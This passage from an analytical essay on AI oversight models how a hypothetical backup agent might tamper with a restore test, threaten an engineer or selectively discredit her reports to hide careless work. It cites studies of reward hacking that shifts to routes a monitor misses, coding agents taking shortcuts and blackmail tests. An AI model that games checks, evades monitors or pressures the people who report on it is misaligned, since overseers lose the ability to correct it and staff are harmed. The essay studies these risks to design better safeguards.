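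*Does it leave the engineer free to persist?* The remark about promotion attaches a penalty to persisting. Telling her "report it if you like, but you have been wrong before" leaves her formally free to report but weakens the confidence she needs to do so. The students Jones and colleagues studied were just as free to keep their correct answers, but many gave them up.

The most useful question is probably whether a reply would work equally well against a true report, because it concerns exactly what the manager stands to lose. But some harmless replies also fail it. "Please wait for the noon restore" delays true and false reports alike, but it is harmless because it leads to a test that can show whether the report is true.

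### When the engineer really has been wrong before

A reporter's past accuracy is relevant evidence, and the manager would be unwise to ignore it. Suppose one backup in twenty fails and the engineer reports nine failures in ten. If she also raises a false alarm after 1 per cent of good backups, the chance that a report from her is right is

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 83 per cent.

If she raises a false alarm after 10 per cent of good backups, the chance falls to about 32 per cent. An absolute ban on mentioning her record would therefore deprive the manager of information he needs.

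But he doesn't need to get it from the agent, which can choose what to mention. The agent could say she was wrong three times without saying whether she had made four reports or 200. *Claude's Constitution* counts selective emphasis and technically true statements as deception when they are meant to create a false impression. The manager should see how many reports she has made and how many were wrong, along with how often the agent's own denials turned out to be wrong.

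He also needs to check how anyone determined that she was wrong three times. If the evidence was a log that the agent could edit, her reports may have been accurate and the agent may have hidden the failures. Counting those reports as mistakes would then let the agent discredit her later reports by tampering with the log. He should count only the mistakes that an independent record confirms.

Even a poor record rarely justifies dismissing a report. If hearing of a failure in time saves the company 500 units, as in the earlier example, a report with a 32 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.32 × 500 = 160 units on average. A test restore almost certainly costs less. Her record can help the manager decide which reports to check first. It matters more when no test is possible, such as when she says that the agent asked for her password, and an unfair attack on her reliability would do the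 most damage in those cases.

A past mistake can be part of a fair objection if it explains how she might be wrong this time. She can check a claim like "This restore used the March key, as the two mistaken reports in April did," while "You have been wrong before" only gives her a reason to distrust herself.

### How an agent can object

Developers' published rules allow disagreement. Under *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should express disagreement through channels that the people in charge of it would endorse, and should prefer raising concerns or declining a task to drastic unilateral action. The document also classifies deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as dishonest, so it would be wrong for Claude to concede a complaint just to keep the peace.

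OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. So an engineer's annoyance shouldn't change the agent's account of a backup, but an instruction to say the backup failed might. The rules rank a developer's instructions above a user's, so the engineer's company could close this gap in the agent's standing instructions. Both AI developers acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

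A legitimate way to object may also make threats less likely. A 2025 study of insider-risk measures found that models blackmailed less often when they had an escalation channel, a recognised way to take a problem to someone who can deal with it. The result doesn't show whether such a channel would also make an agent's objections fairer. Training can also reduce blackmail. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the blackmail rate in a test from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test, so it can no longer show whether an escalation channel would help them.

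At the backup company, a dispute could run as follows:

1. The engineer reports a failure. The manager marks the report as open and uses another tool to make a new copy.
2. He describes the technical claim to the agent in his own words, without naming her.
3. The agent replies to him and not to her, with its evidence and within a fixed length.
4. A neutral reviewer, who gains nothing from either result, repeats the restore.
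5. The report stands until the reviewer has settled it.

A system outside the agent's control records the whole exchange, so the reviewer can see what the agent left out and whether it repeated itself.

Sending the reply to the manager keeps the agent from pressuring the engineer, and an agent that doesn't know who complained can't bring up her past mistakes. But the agent now has to persuade the manager instead, so he should ask the same four questions about what it tells him. The length limit keeps the agent from winning by sheer volume, as the AI persuaders studied by Hackenburg and colleagues seemed to do. The reviewer shouldn't be another copy of the agent's model, because it would probably share the agent's mistakes.

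If the reviewer needs to ask which key the engineer used, an intermediary can pass on the question. This is slow for a dispute the two could have settled in a minute. For routine faults, the company might let the agent post its evidence to the shared queue, where every engineer can read it and someone else checks it first.

Letting a report stand is fair to the agent only if an open report triggers precautions rather than penalties. If the manager lowered the agent's score as soon as anyone complained, a malicious engineer could keep the score low by filing one report after another. She would gain much less if her reports led only to precautions, such as making a new copy and testing a restore. When the reviewer finds that a report was mistaken, the manager should record it as a mistake rather than as misconduct by the person who filed it, or people will report only what they can prove.

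Some disputes will stay open. If the engineer says the agent asked for her password and the agent denies it, no restore can show who is right. The manager can still change the password and start recording the agent's messages without deciding whom to believe.

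## When blocking one route pushes an agent to the other

Every safeguard described so far blocks one route and leaves others open. If a company puts its restore log out of the backup agent's reach, the agent may do better work, or it may start pressuring the engineer. When misconduct shifts from a blocked route to an open one, criminologists call it displacement. Whether a protected log leads to displacement depends largely on how the manager combines the log with what the engineer tells him.

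### One failure and two alarms

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the agent can do tonight's backup properly, which takes 6 units of effort, or do a careless job that fails. After a failure, the restore test and the engineer each independently raise the alarm with probability 0.8. A correction is as bad for the agent as 10 units of effort. Silencing the test takes 2 units, and silencing the engineer takes 3.

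If the manager corrects the agent only when he gets both alarms, a failure leads to correction with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A careless agent that interferes with neither alarm therefore expects to lose 6.4. If it silences the test, the manager can never get both alarms, so the agent loses only 2.

If the manager acts on a warning from either the test or the engineer, he misses a failure only when neither gives one, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The careless agent now expects to lose 9.6. If it silences only the test, it loses 2 by doing so and still faces a 0.8 chance that the engineer reports the failure. Its expected loss is then 2 + 8 = 10, which is worse than if it had left both alone.

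| What the agent does | Total cost if correction needs both alarms | Total cost if either alarm is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Careless work, no interference | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Careless work, silences the test | 2 | 10 |
| Careless work, silences the engineer | 3 | 11 |
| Careless work, silences both | 5 | 5 |
| Proper work | 6 | 6 |

When correction needs both alarms, the agent tampers with the test. Suppose the company then hardens the test so that the agent can no longer silence it. The agent's cheapest remaining option is to silence the engineer, at a cost of 3, so stopping the tampering has given it a reason to threaten a member of staff.

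When either alarm alone is enough to reveal the failure, the agent starts by silencing both, for a loss of 5. If the company hardens the test, the agent loses 9.6 by working carelessly, 11 by working carelessly and silencing the engineer, and 6 by working properly, so it works properly. The engineer is safer too, although the company has done nothing to protect her, because silencing her no longer hides the failure.

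A manager can end up requiring both alarms unintentionally, for example if the engineer only passes on what the test shows. If the test catches eight failures in ten and she passes on eight in ten of those, the manager again hears of 64 per cent. Keeping a failure from the manager is just as hard for the agent as when the manager insists on both alarms, because it can block either the test or the engineer. The company may believe that it has two safeguards, even though the agent has to defeat only one.

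### Substitutes and complements

The agent's two forms of interference can be substitutes or complements. Economists call two goods substitutes if a higher price for one makes people buy more of the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if it makes people buy less of both, as with printers and ink.

When correction needs both alarms, silencing the test saves the agent 6.4 if the engineer can still report and nothing if she is silent. The two forms of interference are substitutes because each makes the other pointless. When either alarm is enough, silencing the test saves 9.6 − 8 = 1.6 while the engineer can still report, which is less than the 2 the agent gives up to silence it. Once she is silent, silencing the test saves 8. Each form of interference now makes the other more valuable, so they are complements.

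The manager therefore has very different amounts of work to do. Let *a* be the cost of silencing the test, *b* the cost of silencing the engineer and *w* the cost of proper work. With the probabilities in this example, the agent works properly if

- *a* and *b* are both greater than *w*, when correction needs both alarms;
- *a* + *b* is greater than *w*, when either alarm is enough.

If the overseer acts only when both alarms sound, he has to raise the costs of silencing them from 2 and 3 to more than 6 each. If he acts on either alarm, raising the cost of silencing the test from 2 to 3.1 is enough.

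Protecting both the test and the engineer also works when correction requires both alarms. Suppose the company has hardened the test and raised the agent's loss from silencing her from 3 to 7. The agent now loses 6.4 by working carelessly, 7 by silencing her and 6 by working properly, so it works properly, but the margin is only 0.4. If it lost 6.5 by working properly, it would work carelessly, leave the alarms alone and rely on the 36 per cent chance that the manager doesn't get both. Protection against interference can't fix that, because the gap comes from requiring both alarms.

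### The price of acting on either alarm

A manager who acts on an alarm from either the test or the engineer gets more false alarms than one who relies on only one of them. Suppose one nightly backup in twenty fails, and after a successful backup the test raises a false alarm 2 per cent of the time and the engineer 1 per cent. Over 1,000 nights, 50 backups fail and 950 succeed.

| Manager's rule | Failures he hears about | False alarms |
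|---|---|---|
| Needs both alarms | 32 | About 0.2 |
| Acts on either alarm | 48 | About 28 |

Acting on either alarm reveals 16 more failures and adds 44 investigations. If learning of a failure in time saves the company 500 units, as in earlier examples, the change saves more than it costs unless each investigation costs more than about 180 units.

False alarms also affect the agent's choice. If each one led to a correction, a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would raise the cost of proper work from 6 to 6.3, which is harmless. A 40 per cent rate would raise it to 10, and careless work would then cost less, at 9.6.

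As with a disputed report, an alarm should therefore lead first to a full restore, and to a correction only if the restore confirms the failure. But the correction then depends on a single check again, and an agent that can rig the restore doesn't need to silence anyone. So the restore has to run on a machine that the agent can't reach.

### What happens when police or locks block a crime

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly to find out whether crime moves to nearby streets when police patrol one. CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, reviews this research in *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 found some. Of 33 that looked for a diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls at places or times that nobody targeted, 30 found some.

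The shares, 55 and 91 per cent, don't show how much crime moved or disappeared, and many of the studies couldn't establish what had caused the change. A statistical review of larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), found no significant overall evidence of either effect. Still, blocked crime doesn't necessarily move elsewhere. CREST adds that displacement doesn't mean a measure has failed, since the displaced crime may be rarer or less serious than the crime the measure prevented.

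Of the 38 studies that found displacement, 28 found that crime had moved to another place, which at the backup company would be like forging the log at a different site. A shift from tampering to threats is instead a change of tactics, for which there is little evidence. Two studies linked better door security to new burglary methods, and another found that pirates changed tactics after ships and ports became better guarded.

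The backup agent has a particular failure to hide and may face a correction if it does nothing, unlike a burglar, who can walk away from a good lock without losing anything.

### Smugglers and swindlers who turned to people

Kassa and Costa (2025), in *Corruption as a facilitator of drug trafficking in the port of Rotterdam*, describe something close to a shift from evading sensors to targeting people. Dutch authorities checked 0.1 per cent of the port's cargo in 1994 and 0.5 per cent in 2019, and they now check every container from Latin America. As detection improved, smugglers needed insiders more. In one court case, a customs official who worked on selecting containers before they arrived was accused of taking gifts worth between half a million and almost a million euros. Criminal networks can turn to threats when bribes fail.

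The port resembles a company where correction needs both alarms. If an official can keep a container away from the scanner, the scanner's quality doesn't matter. If the cost example applies here, a better scanner should make the official a more attractive target, and most people who know the port believe this has happened.

The belief that blocking one route pushes people to another is stronger than the evidence for it. Kassa and Costa relied on earlier research, court cases and five interviews, and they cite a study that tested the idea and couldn't robustly confirm it. One law-enforcement official told them that the targets of corruption had changed but that corruption had not grown. Automatic gates made the guard at the barrier irrelevant, so smugglers began looking for people with access to the computer systems. CREST lists only one study in which misconduct moved to new perpetrators,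 and that study is also about Rotterdam, so the two sources shouldn't count as separate cases.

European payment fraud offers another parallel. Since 2020, European rules have required strong customer authentication, which makes payers prove their identity in more than one way. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank report that this has reduced the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, especially with cards. But fraud that manipulates customers into approving a payment themselves is rising. This kind of fraud accounts for more than half the value of fraud in credit transfers across the European Economic Area, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

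Here, too, the thief gets past the barrier through a person, because a customer who approves the payment completes the authentication for the thief. But scams of this kind might have grown even without the new rules. And the thieves deceived their victims about a payment, which is closer to misleading the engineer than to frightening her.

### Companies that changed how they flattered their accounts

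Company managers who want to report higher profits have two broad methods. In accrual-based earnings management, they choose flattering accounting assumptions, such as a low estimate of how many customers will never pay. In real earnings management, they change what the company does, for example by postponing research to reduce this year's costs. This keeps the accounts accurate but may leave the company worse off.

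In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the United States tightened the rules on company reporting with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004) found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* that accrual-based earnings management had risen steadily from 1987 until the Act, then fell significantly. Real earnings management had been declining before the Act and rose significantly after it. They concluded that companies had switched methods.

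Later work has made this look less certain:

- Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended partly on how researchers set up the analysis. The tendency to trade one method for the other was weaker after the Act, and they caution against assuming that the two are substitutes.
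- *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* disputes the switch altogether. It found that companies reduced both methods at first. Accrual-based management later returned to its old level, while real earnings management stayed lower.

If the switch did happen, it was from falsifying a record to arranging events so that an accurate record looks good. The backup agent would make the same switch if it lost access to the log and began copying only the table that the restore test loads. A manager who has just protected his log should probably check for that before checking for threats, since the agent can do it without contacting anyone.

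### Penalising one shortcut in AI training

The clearest evidence about AI comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small language model on a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model returned its answer with a program that tested it, and earned full reward if the answer passed that test. It could therefore cheat by substituting a test that passes anything, deleting the rule about using each number once, or swapping in an easier puzzle.

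A monitor detected only one form of cheating, substituted tests. Without a penalty, the model learned to substitute the test in most attempts. When every attempt the monitor flagged was penalised, the model stopped substituting tests entirely and instead deleted the rule in about 26 per cent of attempts, up from 1.6 per cent before this stage of training. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. A developer who trusted the monitor might have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

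Any one of these tricks was enough to earn the reward, so blocking the most popular one made another more common. A penalty worked better in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where honest performance recovered and kept improving. The penalties there could use information about whether the model had really hacked, rather than relying on a monitor with a known blind spot. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results are what one would expect if a penalty deters cheating when it covers every route and redirects it when it covers only one. Other training experiments have found that penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

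To get round this problem, Ward and colleagues also tried adding spare parameters to the model and letting flagged attempts change only those, without penalising anything. When they switched the spare parameters off after training, the rate of cheating fell to nearly zero, including the kinds the monitor couldn't recognise. Cheating had earned its full reward throughout training, so training didn't push the model towards tricks the monitor would miss. The result is promising, but it comes from an arithmetic puzzle. If an agent learns to threaten people over weeks of work, that habit may not be confined to the spare parameters.

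Another response is to keep adding penalties as new tricks appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates this. Some penalised behaviours persist, so the list of them tends to grow during training and needs continual maintenance.

### Cutting off the network

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) observed displacement in models that had already finished training. They gave coding agents real software bugs to fix. The actual fixes were public, so an agent with internet access could look them up. They ran the same tasks with and without internet access. The three models they tested also judged, by majority vote, whether each run contained a shortcut. The table shows the results for one agent, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on one set of tasks.

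| Shortcut | Tried, with network | Tried, without | Worked, with network | Worked, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the published repair | 67.8% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 0% |
| Searching the local version history | 19.8% | 38.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Recalling the repair from training data | 32.8% | 57.2% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Anything else | 33.9% | 54.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any shortcut | 90.1% | 91.0% | 79.2% | 34.0% |

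Cutting the network more than halved the share of runs in which a shortcut worked, but it didn't reduce attempts. The agent kept trying to get online and tried every other shortcut more often, so a manager judging the block should know whether he is counting attempts or successes.

On another set of tasks, though, blocking the network raised the share of runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a working shortcut from 17.4 to 24.0 per cent, because the model relied far more on its memory. These figures are less reliable than the ones for attempts. When Ludwig and colleagues checked the judges against people, the two agreed least about whether shortcuts had worked in the runs without the network, and the judges were more inclined to say that they had.

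An explicit instruction did reduce every kind of shortcut. When the prompt told the agents to write their own solution, named the forbidden shortcuts and warned that any solution found that way would be disqualified, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took or tried shortcuts in about 13 per cent of runs. It is encouraging that naming the shortcuts didn't simply prompt the agents to use them. An instruction is still no substitute for blocking the shortcuts, as Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge.

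### Making honesty cheaper

An overseer can also make the honest option easier instead of making each dishonest one harder. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave agents a channel for reporting that their task was defective. In one version of the experiment, the agents used it 95 times, and none of those runs also contained a hack. Cruder shortcuts rose from 6.9 to 9.4 per cent, so some of the misconduct may have shifted to them.

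In the cost example, suppose the agent could admit a failure at a cost of 1, because the manager responded with a new copy and only a mild correction. Admitting failure would then cost the agent less than any form of interference, whichever rule the manager used and whether or not he had hardened anything. It would also cost less than doing the work properly, which costs 6. The manager might end up with an agent that does careless work but admits it. That would be a much better problem than interference, because he would at least know which backups to replace.

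### Misconduct that rises and falls together

Different kinds of misconduct don't always replace one another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked an OpenAI model, o3-mini, as it learned to cheat on programming tests. Its scores on measures of deception about its tools and sabotage of oversight also rose, while both scores fell in a comparison model that didn't learn to cheat. If training can spread misconduct from tests to oversight, then training a model not to forge test results might also make it less inclined to threaten people, but the experiment didn't test this.

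Such benefits may also not extend to every kind of hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models in a way that rewarded hacking, and mixed in either lessons based on a written constitution or ordinary chat. On one test of reward hacking, the models given the constitution lessons hacked 24 to 26 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for the others. On another test, they hacked at least as much as the others. A company that measured only the first kind of hacking would have concluded that the lessons worked.

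None of these experiments gave a model the opportunity both to falsify a sensor and to silence a person. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether an AI agent starts acting against people when its overseers make the sensors harder to falsify. Researchers could easily simulate this by varying whether the manager needs both alarms before acting or acts on either one, hardening the restore test in half the runs, and counting the messages in which the agent pressures the engineer. The cost example predicts that hardening will increase those messages when the manager needs both alarms and reduce them when he acts on either.

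### What the cost example leaves out

The agent in the example compares the consequences of each route, but a real one may act mainly from habit. *Invitations to Search* (2026) told coding agents that they were in a sandbox or that nothing they did would persist, and found no detectable rise in how often they exploited a weakness. If fear of consequences had been holding them back, they should have done so more often. The samples were small, with only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a true rate of 5 per cent, so the result rules out only large effects. Rewording the agent's goal had a large effect. Agents also came across hidden files and left them alone, apparently because using them wasn't part of the job as they understood it.

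An agent of this kind won't reconsider its options as soon as the company hardens its log. It may keep trying the blocked route, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did when it had no network. But further training can push it to the other route by rewarding whatever still works. Displacement might then appear after the next update, when nobody connects it with a change made to the log several months earlier.

The example also assumes that the agent knows every route and the manager's rule. An agent that doesn't know about the engineer can't threaten her. If the manager needs both alarms and the test is hardened, such an agent would compare 6.4 with 6 and do proper work, until it learned about her, for example from an e-mail. But an agent that wrongly believes the manager needs both alarms may threaten the engineer even though it would gain nothing, so a manager who acts on either alarm has good reason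 to say so.

Most importantly, the two alarms may depend on each other. Suppose the manager acts on either alarm, but the engineer gets most of her information from the test. If the agent silences the test, the engineer's chance of noticing a failure drops from 0.8 to 0.2. The agent's expected loss from silencing the test alone is then 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is less than the 5 for silencing both and the 6 for proper work. The manager's rule hasn't changed, but it no longer protects him because both alarms rely largely on the test.

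### Which protection should come first

Suppose the company starts in the worse position, where the manager acts only if both alarms sound, so the agent needs to silence only one. The company can harden the test, protect the engineer by raising the cost of silencing her to 7, or have the manager act on either alarm alone. The table uses the same costs as before and assumes that the engineer has her own source of information.

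| What the company changes | What the agent then does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Tampers with the test |
| Hardens the test | Silences the engineer |
| Acts on either alarm | Silences the test and the engineer |
| Protects the engineer | Tampers with the test |
| Hardens the test and acts on either alarm | Proper work |
| Protects the engineer and acts on either alarm | Proper work |
| Hardens the test and protects the engineer | Proper work, by a margin of 0.4 |

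At least with these numbers, the company needs to make two of the three changes, and any two are enough. Hardening the test alone makes things worse for the engineer by exposing her, and so does acting on her word alone. Protecting her first doesn't carry this risk, though the agent keeps tampering with the test in the meantime, as it was already doing.

This supports the following order:

1. Protect the engineer. The company can stop the agent from messaging her directly and take away its control over her accounts in an afternoon, before it touches the log.
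2. Give her a source of information besides the log, such as restoring a few files herself. Without this, acting on either alarm achieves little.
3. Harden the test and begin acting on either alarm, preferably on the same day. Either alarm should start a full restore on a machine the agent can't reach.
4. Make it cheap for the agent to admit a failure.
5. Plant a few faults after each change, and again after each update of the agent, to see whether the engineer still reports them.

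Hardening the test comes after protecting the engineer but is no less important. People are often easier to influence than a protected log, and the company can't be sure how much harder its measures have made it to silence her. If they have raised the difficulty only to 4, the hardened test and the new rule still make proper work the agent's easiest option.

For misconduct that only the engineer sees, such as a request for her password, there is no test to harden. The manager will find out only if the engineer feels able to report it.
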